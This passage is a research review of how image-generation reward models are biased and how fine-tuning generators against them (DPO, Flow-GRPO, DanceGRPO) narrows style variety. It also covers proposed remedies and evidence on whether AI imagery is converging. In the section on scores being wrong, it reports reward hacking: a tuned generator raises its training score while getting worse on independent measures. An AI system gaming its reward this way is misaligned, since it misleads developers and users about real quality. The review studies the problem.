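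Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, gives another reason to check biases measured on generated faces against real ones. Xu made the skin in each picture slightly lighter or darker, changing nothing else. On 54 generated pictures, the LAION predictor's scores rose with darker skin. On 210 real photographs, the effect was less than a sixth as large and ran in the opposite direction. Both lightening and darkening the skin in real photographs tended to lower the score, and changing the lightness of the background lowered it about as much. Xu concludes that the predictor mainly rewards an unaltered picture. Results differed among the four scorers in the study, and changing skin lightness is a much smaller step than changing a person's apparent race, so the finding does not contradict Abdel Magid and colleagues.

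Some bias comes from the annotators. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank faces in groups of four and told them that all the faces were generated, though half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, people tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher, even when asked to judge image quality, and this tendency was stronger when they were asked to follow their aesthetic preference.

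The researchers then edited 40 facial features, one at a time, to see how the scores changed. For four of five preference-trained models, attractiveness correlated with the score more strongly than any other feature did. The correlation was 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS, but only 0.30 for ImageReward. When each picture had a detailed caption, the link disappeared for ImageReward and usually weakened for the others. The link may be weaker for ImageReward because its annotators' instructions said the least about personal preference.

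The rating studies also found that people's tastes agree most about which faces are attractive, so a wider and more varied group of raters would probably not remove this bias. It arises because people mistake the attractiveness of the person pictured for the quality of the picture.

### When extra detail lowers the score

Ugly pictures lose because matching the prompt counts for too little, but giving it too much weight also causes a problem. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues found that reward models built on CLIP or BLIP often score a plain image higher than a richly detailed one for the same short prompt.

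Their explanation treats a picture and its prompt as quantities of information. Let T be the information in the text, M the part of it that the picture matches, and E everything in the picture that the text doesn't mention. They approximate CLIP's score as

score ≈ M / √(T · (M + E))

If a prompt contains 4 units of information, a plain picture that shows only those 4 scores 4/√(4 × 4) = 1. Adding 12 units of background, texture and atmosphere lowers the score to 4/√(4 × 16) = 0.5, although the picture still shows everything the user asked for. The formula is an analogy, since CLIP doesn't calculate these quantities, but it shows how a similarity measure can lower the score of a more detailed picture.

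To correct this, Ba and colleagues had a language model elaborate 360,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic and made new images from them with strong generators. They then trained new scores to rank these images above the ones that Pick-a-Pic's users had chosen. On such pairs, the new scores ranked the image from the elaborated prompt higher 100% of the time, compared with 75.4% for PickScore, 71.6% for HPSv2, 58.0% for ImageReward and 52.8% for CLIP.

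A perfect result is a reason for doubt here, because the way the researchers built the dataset makes the elaborated image the right answer in every such pair. A model could get full marks by recognising the look of the stronger generators. On pairs that Pick-a-Pic users had judged themselves, the best of the new scores was right 66.4% of the time and PickScore 74.8%. A small user study provides better evidence. Ten people compared images for 300 prompts, and in 71.4% of comparisons they preferred a generator tuned with the combined new score to one tuned with PickScore.

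The repair also adds a preference for pictures full of detail. Ba and colleagues show that one of their scores can keep an image simple when the prompt says "simple". But a user who likes empty compositions and doesn't say so will get worse results than before.

CLIP's scores matched the verdict on anti-aesthetic prompts 91% of the time, but were barely better than guessing at picking out the detailed images. A developer who gives more weight to how well an image fits the prompt improves results on anti-aesthetic prompts, but may make the score worse at recognizing detail. PickScore did fairly well on both, so a reasonable compromise is possible.

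### Which faults better data could cure

A score can go wrong for three separate reasons, though critics tend to present all these results as one failure. The raters may be a narrow group whose average taste differs from other people's. The model may be biased, either because it learned a shortcut or because its annotators answered a different question from the one the developers meant to ask. Or the raters may persistently disagree, so no single number can match them all.

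New ratings of the same images could distinguish between these causes. If new raters from elsewhere agree with one another but reject the score's ranking, the original group was too narrow. If the original raters also reject the ranking when asked clearly, the model is biased. If raters stand by their earlier choices but disagree with one another, the problem is using one number to represent them all. None of these audits made all three comparisons, so the causes have to be inferred.

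A narrow pool of raters is, at least in principle, the easiest fault to fix. The LAION predictor relied heavily on a few dozen volunteers, and a developer could replace them with thousands of people from many countries. That would change which pictures score highest, but the new ranking would still not be right for everybody, because where countries differ in taste, a worldwide average may suit none of them.

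Better data could also remove much of the models' bias. Developers could collect comparisons in which the requested ugly image beats a pretty one. People largely agree on whether a picture is as blurred or as angry as the prompt requested, because that judgement depends little on personal taste. This is why Qwen3-VL's ratings matched theirs so well. The tests that Guo and colleagues offer in defence of aesthetic pluralism therefore mostly show a fault that a single score need not have.

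Changing the question also helps, as Mannering and colleagues found with their two instructions. They also tried correcting finished scores by adding a term that offsets the attractiveness of the face. After they fitted the correction on 1,000 images, the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score on 9,000 others from Stable Diffusion 3.5 fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The method needs a separate measure of the cause of the bias, so it works only for known biases. Bias can also come from sources other than preference data. CLIP shifted faces towards White people although it hadn't learned from any preference votes, so a developer who starts from CLIP may have to correct that too.

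More data cannot make one number represent tastes that really differ. Taylor and colleagues write that any attempt to express aesthetic quality as a single number "will be deeply flawed". Their audit cannot establish this, because a narrow group of raters and a training set full of photographs might be enough to explain Picasso's low scores. The rating studies support the claim better, because people in them persistently disagree about abstract paintings, and more votes would measure that disagreement more precisely without removing it.

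## What training against a score does to the images

Training a generator to raise a score could make minority styles disappear, even if the score predicted average taste perfectly. The extent of the loss depends on the training method and on how close the developer keeps the tuned generator to its base model.

### Training on pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a generator on pairs of images with a marked winner and loser, without a separate reward model. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the base model and gives each image x an implicit reward:

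implicit reward of x = β · ln(p_new(x) / p_base(x))

Here p_new(x) is the chance that the generator in training produces x for the prompt, p_base(x) is the same chance for the frozen copy, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The implicit reward starts at zero because the two models start out identical, and it rises as the generator in training becomes more likely to produce x. Training uses these implicit rewards in place of scores in the Bradley–Terry loss, so each update makes the winner more likely relative to the loser.

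Calculating these probabilities exactly takes too much computation for diffusion and flow models, so developers approximate them. They add the same amount of noise to both images and measure how much better the new network removes it than the frozen one does.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so it can fall even as both the winning and losing kinds of image become rarer. Suppose a generator makes each kind 20% of the time. If training cuts the winning kind to 10% and the losing kind to 5%, the loss falls. The other 25 percentage points go to images that no annotator compared.

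Lee and colleagues saw both probabilities fall in this way while training Krea 2, with several different mixtures of preference data. They point out that this would be welcome if both images in a pair were worse than what the generator already makes, but that isn't always the case. Their generator drifted from what it had learned in its original training, and fine-grained artifacts appeared. They changed the loss to reduce the drift.

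### Training on groups

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, two methods from 2025, train an image generator by scoring its own images with a reward model. Both adapt group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers first developed for language models.

A flow model normally follows a fixed path from its starting noise, so there are no choices along the way for training to reinforce. Both methods therefore add fresh noise at every step, which gives each step a probability that training can raise or lower. Flow-GRPO also corrects each step so that the added noise doesn't change the overall distribution of images.

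1. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt.
2. The reward model scores each finished image.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the image's advantage.
4. Training makes the steps that led to images with positive advantages more likely, and the steps that led to images with negative advantages less likely. A limit on each update, called clipping, prevents sudden jumps.
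5. The developer may also subtract a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the base model.

Training against a score works well when the task has a right answer. For example, Liu and colleagues report in their survey that Flow-GRPO raised a generator's accuracy at rendering text from 59% to 92%.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes trouble for taste because it removes the information about how strong a preference is. Suppose a group of images is half in style A and half in style B, with no other differences. If 55% of choices favour A, its score is 0.20 higher. The standard deviation is then 0.10, so the A images get an advantage of +1 and the B images −1. If 95% of choices favoured A, its score would be 2.9 higher, but the advantages would still be +1 and −1.

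In practice the images in a group also differ in quality, which widens the spread of scores, so style counts for less. This helps less as generators improve, because more of the remaining difference between images is in style. Lee and colleagues partly avoid the problem by dropping prompts whose images all score about the same, or giving them less weight.

### What a 55:45 preference turns into

With the penalty included, training aims to maximise

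average score − β · (average of ln(p_new(x) / p_base(x)) over the new generator's images)

The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. The generator that maximises the whole expression makes each image with a probability proportional to

p_base(x) · e^(r(x)/β)

where r(x) is the image's score. DPO has the same optimum, because its implicit reward is this formula solved for r, apart from a constant that cancels within each pair.

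Suppose the base model makes styles A and B equally often, and people choose A over B 55% of the time. The score gap is ln(55/45), so the formula gives odds of (55/45)^(1/β) in favour of A.

| β | Share of images in style A | Images in style B per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45,000 |
| 0.5 | 60% | about 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 88% | about 12,000 |
| 0.05 | 98% | about 1,800 |
| 0.02 | over 99.99% | about 4 |

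At β = 1, the generator's output matches the votes. At β = 0.02, style B almost disappears, although 45% of choices favoured it. The score is accurate throughout. The minority style disappears because the training maximises the score, so better data or a less biased reward model would not prevent this.

A base model that produces mostly style B limits A's share somewhat, but only when the penalty is strong. If 80% of the base model's images are in style B, A makes up 65% of images after training at β = 0.1 and more than 99.9% at β = 0.02.

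The value of β means little without the scale of the scores, because multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Some researchers set the penalty very low or leave it out. *DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) left it out of its Flow-GRPO comparison runs because it slowed the improvement in quality too much. Without a penalty, the optimum is a generator that makes only the highest-scoring kind of image.

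Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, show that a GRPO update also moves towards a target of this exponential form, proportional to the old probability times e^advantage. In the two-style group, with advantages of +1 and −1, reaching that target would raise A from 50% to 88% in one update. Clipping and small learning steps keep each update well short of its target, but each one starts where the last one ended.

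### How the collapse happens

Real training usually stops before it reaches the optimum, so the route matters too. Liu, Huang and colleagues describe it by treating the images for one prompt as a mixture of modes, or groups of similar images. If w is a mode's share of the images, then

rate of change of w = w · (the mode's average score − the average score of all images)

A mode grows if its images score above average. As these modes grow, the average rises past the lower-scoring ones, which then start to shrink. In the end only the highest-scoring mode is left.

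For two styles, this equation makes the odds in favour of A grow as e^(score gap × training time). Training for a time t without a penalty therefore gives the same mixture as the penalised optimum with β = 1/t. In this simplified picture, stopping early has the same effect as setting a stronger penalty, and continued training eventually eliminates style B, however small the score gap is.

If two modes have exactly equal scores, the equation leaves their shares unchanged. In practice, training may still reduce variety. In *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a program to move a point across a square with four equally high peaks of reward. When trained with GRPO, the program ended at one peak 100% of the time, averaged over five runs.

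An average of 100% means that every run ended at the same peak, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. That peak may have been easier to reach. Shekhawat and colleagues blame a feedback loop in which outcomes that are already common get reinforced more often. A style that the base model readily produces could become more common in the same way, even if the score didn't favor it.

Tan and colleagues explain why a common safeguard against collapse in language models fails in flow models. The safeguard rewards entropy, a measure of how random the model's choices are. At each step, a flow model trained against a score moves to a point that the network predicts and adds noise of a fixed strength. Training changes where the steps lead but not how much noise they add, so the entropy of each step stays constant even when all the portraits come to show nearly the same face.

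Another problem with the standard penalty is that it is weakest in the early steps, which affect variety most. Liu, Huang and colleagues made sets of images that shared some of their steps and then diverged. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in variety, which makes sense because a picture's overall structure settles early. The penalty is weak in those steps because it divides by the variance of the added noise, which is largest then.

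### When the score is wrong as well

Training also exploits errors in the score. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that tuning the generator FLUX.1 Dev with Flow-GRPO raised its HPSv2.1 score, the training target, from 0.310 to 0.367. The generator's result on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects in the right number, colour and position, fell from 0.663 to 0.517. Its average on a separate aesthetic predictor fell from 6.42 to 5.89. Tuning with DanceGRPO gave a similar pattern.

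This is reward hacking. In the 55:45 case, the tuned generator makes more of what a real majority wants, but here it scores higher while getting worse by other measures, so even the majority may be worse off. Chen and colleagues trace the problem to biases in the reward model, which tends to give high scores to smooth, glossy images. In one of their examples, a prompt asked for minimalism, and an oily, overworked picture scored well. When they added the word "realistic" to the prompt, the glossy picture's score dropped.

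Flow-GRPO's GenEval result partly recovered, to 0.636, when training included a second reward, CLIP's measure of how well an image matches its prompt. Liu and colleagues also describe GARDO, a method that penalises images whose reward scores are uncertain, since a generator can get inflated scores on kinds of images for which the reward model had little training data.

### Three kinds of variety

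Researchers use the word "diversity" for three properties that can change separately:

- **Variety within one prompt** is how much the images differ when the generator answers the same prompt many times.
- **Range of styles** is how many different looks the generator produces across all its prompts.
- **Obedience to a requested style** is whether the generator delivers a particular look when the user asks for it.

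A generator might make a neon street every time someone asks for "a street at night" but produce a convincing film noir image when asked for one. It lacks variety within the first prompt, but it follows requests for a particular style. Another generator might vary the buildings, people and camera angle each time but make every picture equally glossy. It would do well on many tests of variety within a prompt despite its narrow range of styles.

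Tan and colleagues measured how much images made from the same prompt vary. They made 100 images for each of 85 prompts and calculated the Vendi Score, which is roughly the number of clearly different images in a set. They compared the images using DINO, a network that summarises what a picture shows. Tuning FLUX.1 Dev with Flow-GRPO and PickScore cut the Vendi Score from 5.14 to 2.82.

Some of that loss of variety may be welcome. If the base model sometimes makes mangled hands and the tuned one doesn't, variety falls but the images improve. The Vendi Score measures only variety, so it doesn't distinguish losing a defect from losing a style.

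Tan and colleagues also compared generators from different developers. SDXL, an older model without preference fine-tuning, scored 8.50, while Qwen-Image, whose developers used both DPO and GRPO, scored 2.77. These models differ in many ways besides fine-tuning, so the before-and-after result for FLUX.1 Dev is better evidence of the effects of fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues tested the other kinds of variety with DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts that specify how the image should look. One is for a silver fire hydrant in the Rococo style, and others specify a person's features, a number of objects or a kind of lighting. The table gives results for generators tuned on HPSv2.1 alone, with Chen and colleagues' own method, D²-Align, in the last column.

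| | FLUX.1 Dev (base) | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | D²-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between faces (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Coverage of art styles | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.253 |
| Variety of layout within a prompt | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 | 0.636 |
| Spread of colour, brightness and contrast | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 | 0.412 |

To measure style coverage, the researchers matched each generated image to the painting in the WikiArt collection with the most similar style. They then estimated how much of the collection the generator could match, as a fraction of what real paintings match. Training with Flow-GRPO cut that fraction by about three quarters. The prompts had named 27 styles, so the loss is hard to justify as the removal of defects.

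The coverage figure depends on both how varied the images are and how well the generator follows prompts. It falls if the generator ignores the word "Rococo", but it doesn't measure whether the Rococo prompt itself produced a Rococo picture. Human evaluators also saw the difference. Twenty of them compared five generators on 80 sets of images and chose the one that best reflected the requested variety. They chose the base model 18.2% of the time for style and 26.7% for colour and light, compared with 8.6% and 7.7% for Flow-GRPO.

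### Remedies and their price

The standard remedy is the KL penalty. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, it restored about a third of the variety that Flow-GRPO had lost, but removed more than half of the gain in PickScore. Their own methods, Perc-EC and Perc-VC, do better. Both build a measure called perceptual entropy into the reward. It measures how widely images scatter in the feature space of a network that recognises content. Perc-EC rewards the scatter directly, while Perc-VC keeps it in line with the scatter of the generator's internal representation. The versions below use PickScore's own image encoder as the network.

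| FLUX.1 Dev, tuned on PickScore | Vendi Score | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.14 | 0.226 |
| Flow-GRPO | 2.82 | 0.243 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 3.64 | 0.233 |
| Perc-VC, weight 0.03 | 3.61 | 0.246 |
| Perc-VC, weight 0.10 | 5.44 | 0.240 |
| Perc-EC, weight 0.10 | 6.41 | 0.235 |

With the low weight, Perc-VC kept about as much variety as the KL penalty did and scored higher than plain Flow-GRPO. With the higher weight, it restored all the lost variety and kept about four fifths of the gain in PickScore. Each training round took only 1% longer, or 3% longer with DINO as the encoder. The main drawback is that keeping variety high lowers the score. The quality figures come from reward models, which share many biases, so they are weaker evidence than human judgements would be.

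To address this problem, *DiverseGRPO* groups the images for each prompt by visual similarity and adds a bonus of 0.7 · √(N/n) to each image's score, where N is the number of images for the prompt and n is the number in that image's group. If 12 of 16 images fall into one group and four into another, each image in the larger group gets a bonus of about 0.8 and each image in the smaller group gets 1.4. The method also applies a stronger penalty in the first few steps and none afterwards.

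In the 55:45 example, if the groups matched the two styles, this bonus would stop style A at about 60% of the images, because beyond that point the extra bonus for the rarer style outweighs A's lead of 0.20. But the bonus rewards any rare group, including deformed images, so the quality score for those images has to be low enough to offset it.

Liu, Huang and colleagues report that their method produces 14% to 19% more visual variety than plain Flow-GRPO across two generators and two reward models, with slightly higher quality scores. They measure this gain against Flow-GRPO, not the base model, so it doesn't show how much of the base model's variety survived. The method needs extra computation to compare every pair of images in a group, and applying the stronger penalty to more steps adds further computation for limited gains.

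D²-Align corrects the score instead of rewarding variety. Chen and colleagues first freeze the generator and learn an adjustment to the reward model's numerical summary of the prompt, then train the generator on the adjusted score. The adjustment is similar to their earlier step of adding the word "realistic" by hand. The trained generator did better than the base model on all four measures in the DivGenBench table, and its HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.310 to 0.343. In a separate test with 100 prompts and five generators, 20 people preferred its images overall 48.2% of the time.

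D²-Align takes 3,000 steps to learn the adjustment but then trains the generator for only 20. Chen and colleagues trained the Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO versions for 300. The shorter training could explain part of the difference. SRPO, another method that ran for 20 steps, also covered more art styles than the base model did. But its HPSv2.1 score fell below the base model's, so a short run alone doesn't explain why D²-Align improved both style coverage and score.

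In the 55:45 case the score has no bias to correct, but a different form of penalty would help. The usual penalty averages over the new generator's own images, so it rises by only β · ln 2, or about 0.7β, when the generator goes from an even mixture to style A alone. Liu and colleagues describe DDRL, which averages over the training pictures instead. Its penalty grows without limit as the generator stops producing a style found in the training data. If the data contained both styles equally, style B would make up about 5% of the images at β = 0.02, instead of 0.004% with the usual penalty.

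Shekhawat and colleagues divide each image's reward by the number of similar images in its group. Suppose six neon streets and two noir ones all score 8. Each neon street then gets a reward of about 1.3 and each noir one gets 4, so training shifts towards noir until the two are equally common. In the task with four peaks, this method kept 24% to 26% of the outcomes on each peak. However, the average reward fell from 6.96 to 4.59 because the points no longer clustered as tightly at the top of one peak.

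The method is meant to produce each outcome in proportion to its reward, which requires a reward scale with a meaningful zero. Bradley–Terry scores don't have one. If style A scored 0.20 and the other style scored 0, every image would be in style A. Adding 5 to both scores would make the split 51:49. Using e^score as the reward would make it 55:45, which matches the votes. A developer who adopts the method still has to decide how common a minority style should be.

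### When the user asks for something ugly

The critics' main complaint is about how well tuned generators follow prompts. Guo and colleagues gave their 300 anti-aesthetic prompts to several generators and to tuned versions of them. DanceFlux is FLUX.1 Dev trained with DanceGRPO on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. Playground v2.5 is a version of SDXL tuned for looks. Two others are versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with Flow-GRPO, one to raise PickScore and the other to do well on GenEval.

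The researchers used HPSv3 to measure how conventionally attractive each image was, scoring it against the ordinary version of its prompt. A low score for the anti-aesthetic image, far below that of the ordinary one, suggests that the generator did as the user asked.

| Generator | HPSv3 score of the anti-aesthetic image | Drop from the ordinary image |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev | 9.07 | 3.17 |
| DanceFlux | 12.78 | 1.11 |
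| SDXL | 4.44 | 4.04 |
| Playground v2.5 | 7.13 | 4.17 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 6.54 | 5.18 |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | 10.68 | 2.78 |
| The same, tuned on GenEval | 6.55 | 4.93 |
| Nano Banana | 2.74 | 9.35 |

DanceFlux did worst at following anti-aesthetic prompts. In about 64% of cases, a language model judged that the image DanceFlux made from the anti-aesthetic prompt fitted that prompt no better than the image it made from the ordinary prompt. FLUX.1 Dev succeeded significantly more often, even though Guo and colleagues think its developers had probably already tuned it to make attractive images.

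The two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium give the clearest comparison because they share a base model and a training algorithm. Training on GenEval left the HPSv3 score of the anti-aesthetic images almost unchanged, while training on PickScore raised it by about 4 points. The choice of reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the images prettier than the user had asked for.

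But the version tuned on PickScore did not fail significantly more often than its base model, as judged by the language model (p = 0.57). The judge counted even a slight move towards the requested look as a success, so the tuned generator may have moved less far than the base model and still passed. That would fit the tests of the scores, in which PickScore did much better on anti-aesthetic prompts than HPSv2.1, one of the two scores used to tune DanceFlux.

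Playground succeeded less often than SDXL, but its HPSv3 score dropped slightly more in response to the request. Its images were more attractive to begin with and remained so. Playground's training also differs from SDXL's in other ways, so the comparison is a weak test of preference fine-tuning.

Emotions gave a clearer result. Guo and colleagues added "happy", "sad", "angry" and "fearful" to 30 otherwise neutral prompts and used BLIP to rate from 0 to 1 how well each face matched the emotion. For angry faces, DanceFlux averaged 0.27, compared with 0.51 for its base model, FLUX.1 Dev. For happy faces, DanceFlux scored higher than the base model, with 0.61 against 0.50. DanceFlux can therefore draw expressive faces, but it usually produced a neutral or even cheerful face when the prompt specified a negative emotion.

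Google's Nano Banana had by far the largest drop in conventional good looks and scored 0.84 for angry faces. It is a closed system, so we can't tell from its success which kind of training works.

Lee and colleagues use a separate reward to keep Krea 2 following its prompts. A judge model checks each image against a list of specific requirements for its prompt instead of giving one overall score, so a general preference for pretty pictures has less influence on the result. This helps only with requirements the prompt states.

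### Collapse before the generator starts

Some developers add a prompt expander, a language model that fills in what users leave out by rewriting a short request as a detailed description for the generator. The expander can determine a picture's style. Lee and colleagues trained Krea 2's expander with rewards for image quality and for faithfulness to the request. They warn that such a model can also collapse into a single safe house style, especially when the image rewards dominate.

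They therefore added a reward for visual variety among images from the same prompt. When they tried reducing its weight during training, variety held up at first, but once the weight became too small, the expander quickly collapsed "toward less varied generations". They concluded that the variety reward had to stay on throughout training.

Lee and colleagues give no figures for this, but Shekhawat and colleagues measured the effect in a similar system. They trained a small language model to rewrite prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, using a reward that combined the LAION predictor's score and CLIP's measure of fit. After ordinary GRPO training, the Vendi Score of the rewrites was 1.01, which means the model gave practically the same rewrite every time. For "A snowman standing in the yard", the images were all similar night scenes.

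Yet the Vendi Score of the images was 8.76, about the same as the 8.60 for Stable Diffusion without any rewriting. The generator still started from fresh noise each time, so details varied even when the description stayed the same. A test of variety within one prompt can therefore fail to show that a rewriter gives every picture the same mood or setting.

Dividing the rewards by the number of similar images raised the images' Vendi Score, a measure of variety, to 13.04, with no loss of fit to the prompt compared with ordinary GRPO. The Vendi Score reached 20.13 when Shekhawat and colleagues dropped the aesthetic score and rewarded every image whose CLIP fit exceeded 0.2. But the average fit was then 0.22, compared with 0.26 for ordinary GRPO under the same reward, so some of the extra variety probably came from images that matched the prompt less closely.

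## Whether generated images are converging on one look, and how far scores are the cause

The claim that generated styles are converging is about the combined output of many generators and their users, so tests of a single generator can't show whether it is true. Two generators can each lose variety without becoming more alike. For example, one might produce a neon street every time and the other a noir street.

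People who complain of an "AI look" usually mean waxy skin, blurred backgrounds and saturated colours. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025) summarises Krea's description, which adds simple symmetrical compositions and softened textures. In Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, which announced a generator developed with Krea, the company said the model overcame the "oversaturated" look. Both companies were promoting a product meant to fix the problem they described.

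*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) reports a study in which 60 social media users evaluated 1,200 generated images. Of these images, 86.5% showed lighter skin tones and 74% showed younger people. Photographs on the web may lean the same way, so we can't tell from these counts how much the generators added. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the images of women that matched their prompts best were those from negatively worded prompts.

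### Telling one generator from another

A classifier can tell which of four leading open generators made an image, so the four do not all share one style. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested HiDream-O1-Dev, FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512. In June 2026 these were the highest-ranked open generators on the Text-to-Image Arena, a public voting site. The researchers gave all four the same prompts, covering 1,000 kinds of object, and made 16,000 images. They trained the classifier on images of 800 kinds and tested it on the other 200, where it named the right generator every time.

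They then trained classifiers on reduced versions of the images, to see where the differences lay. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole image | 100% |
| 38 measurements of texture | 99.8% |
| Estimated surface colours, without the lighting | 99.8% |
| Estimated depth | 87.7% |
| The image shrunk to 2 × 2 pixels | 84.7% |
| A written description of the background | 71.8% |
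| A written description of the style | 68.8% |
| Outlines of the objects | 59.5% |

The result for four pixels is hard to reconcile with a single shared palette. An image that small keeps little except the rough colour and brightness of each quarter, so the generators must differ systematically in at least one of these.

People did much worse than the classifier. Each of 69 participants studied nine images from each of two generators and then sorted ten new ones. They were right 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A one-sentence hint about what to look for raised this to 71.6%. A classifier can use tiny, regular differences that nobody notices, so its perfect score doesn't mean the styles are far apart. The human result is closer to what critics care about, but to interpret it we would have to know how well people can tell two photographers apart after seeing nine pictures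 by each.

*Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) reports that, for the same prompt, images from different generators usually vary more than images from one generator. Each generator's images therefore form a tight cluster, but tight clusters are easy to separate even when they lie close together.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) handles this problem for language models with three average distances: between two answers from one model to the same prompt (D_intra), between answers from two models to the same prompt (D_inter), and between randomly paired answers (D_random). The three combine into

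N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

N measures how alike different models' answers are. It is 1 when another model's answer is as close as a second answer from the same model, and 0 when that answer is no closer than a random one. For 18 language models, one measure of distance gave 0.101 between answers from the same model, 0.176 between answers from different models and 0.895 between random answers. N was therefore about 0.91, so the models were very alike, though still distinguishable. The studies of image generators establish that N is below 1 but not how far below, so it could be 0.9 or 0.3.

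How alike generated images look may also depend on the request. In the examples in *ACVA-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 repeatedly drew wedding rings and hearts for "marriage", and open arms or released birds for "freedom", while other generators produced different images. For "oath" and "promise", three generators shared motifs such as clasped hands and rings. These examples don't show how often such repetition or overlap occurs.

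### Comparisons with photographs and human designers

Generators could differ from one another and still produce less varied images than people do. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) also tests image generators, comparing their images with real photographs that have the same labels or captions. On an entropy-based measure of variety, 20,000 labelled photographs scored 54.15. Two generators came fairly close, DiT-XL-2 at 49.95 and LDM at 47.86, while the older ADM and BigGAN scored only 22.47 and 17.04. Their developers trained all four to imitate labelled photographs, without human preference data, so preference fine-tuning can't explain the shortfall.

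The closest thing to a comparison with human designers is *Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026), a study of web interfaces. In it, 15 language models each wrote the code for 160 interface designs. The researchers, who work at the company Kombai, rated how different pairs of designs were from 0 to 1.

| Designs compared | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Two models from different companies, same brief | 0.592 |
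| A model and a human designer, same brief | 0.764 |
| One model, same goal for two different products | 0.581 |
| Human designers, same goal for two different products | 0.902 |
| One model, two unrelated tasks | 0.811 |

The models' designs resembled one another more than they resembled the human designers' work. Each model also reused its own layouts when the product changed. The human designers adapted a different published design for each task, which probably made their work more varied, while the models were given no reference designs.

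How much a model's designs differed from other companies' had little to do with how much they varied among themselves. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the designs least like other companies' but ranked last for variety among its own. Image generators may follow the same pattern, each with a narrow but recognisable house style. Since the models tested make their designs by writing code, image scores such as HPSv3 probably had little to do with the similarity among those designs. Rusia and colleagues cite two competing explanations for similar results in text: training on human preferences, and the basic objective of predicting likely output.

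### What happens when artists adopt generators

The images people see also depend on what users ask for and choose to publish. In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, Zhou and Lee (2024) studied more than 4 million artworks by over 50,000 users during the early period of adoption. They found that among artists who took up generators, the most novel subjects became more novel over time, while the average subject became less so. Both peak and average visual novelty, which they measured from pixel-level features of style, fell.

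In a follow-up, *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) studied the subjects of works by 31,076 digital artists from August 2021 to December 2023. They represented the subject of each work as a point in space and drew the smallest convex shape around all the points. The works at the corners of this shape are among the most unusual. On average, artists who used generators contributed 2.2% more corners than comparable artists who didn't, because they made more works. Had they made the same number, they would have contributed 2.1% fewer.

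New subjects also came from more people. The top tenth of contributors among the adopters held nearly 35% of the corners before generators arrived and about 23% by the end of 2023. This is evidence against simple convergence, but the corners are only the extremes, and the middle of the shape could fill up with near-copies at the same time. Zhou and colleagues also left out visual style because they wanted to study the artists' ideas rather than the generator's rendering, so an artist with a new subject may still publish it in the same glossy finish as everyone else.

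De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 61 effect sizes from 19 studies of people working with AI. In the conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), work made with AI was more homogeneous than unaided work by a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.334). If the measurements follow a bell curve, one taken from work made with AI would show more sameness than one from unaided work about 59% of the time. The studies cover ideas, designs and creative writing, and the researchers define homogenisation as reduced diversity of meanings, so the figure is not an estimate for images and does not directly measure sameness of colour or finish.

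### Loops that end in lighthouses

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) demonstrated convergence in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* by connecting the image generator SDXL to LLaVA, a model that describes images. SDXL made an image from a prompt, LLaVA described it in 50 words or fewer, and the description became the next prompt. The researchers repeated this 100 times from each of 100 varied prompts at seven settings of randomness, for a total of 700 loops.

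The loops' final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night. Hintze and colleagues call the result "visual elevator music". One loop began with a prime minister reading strategy documents and ended with a luxurious red room.

The number 12 has been given too much weight. When the researchers grouped the loops separately at each randomness setting, they found 14 to 20 groups. Pooling loops that end in the same places should give about the same number, so the drop to 12 suggests that the count depends on the grouping method. Some groups are also very broad, such as landscapes and animals in dramatic light. And LLaVA was told to describe each image "in vivid, artistic terms", which could make any scene more dramatic.

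Still, the loops converged even though SDXL had no preference fine-tuning. Hintze and colleagues also combined each of four generators, one of them a version of Playground tuned for looks, with each of four describing models. The choice of describing model explained 13.6% of the variance in how much the description changed from one step to the next, and the choice of generator explained 0.2%. If aesthetic tuning drove this kind of drift, the choice of generator should have explained more.

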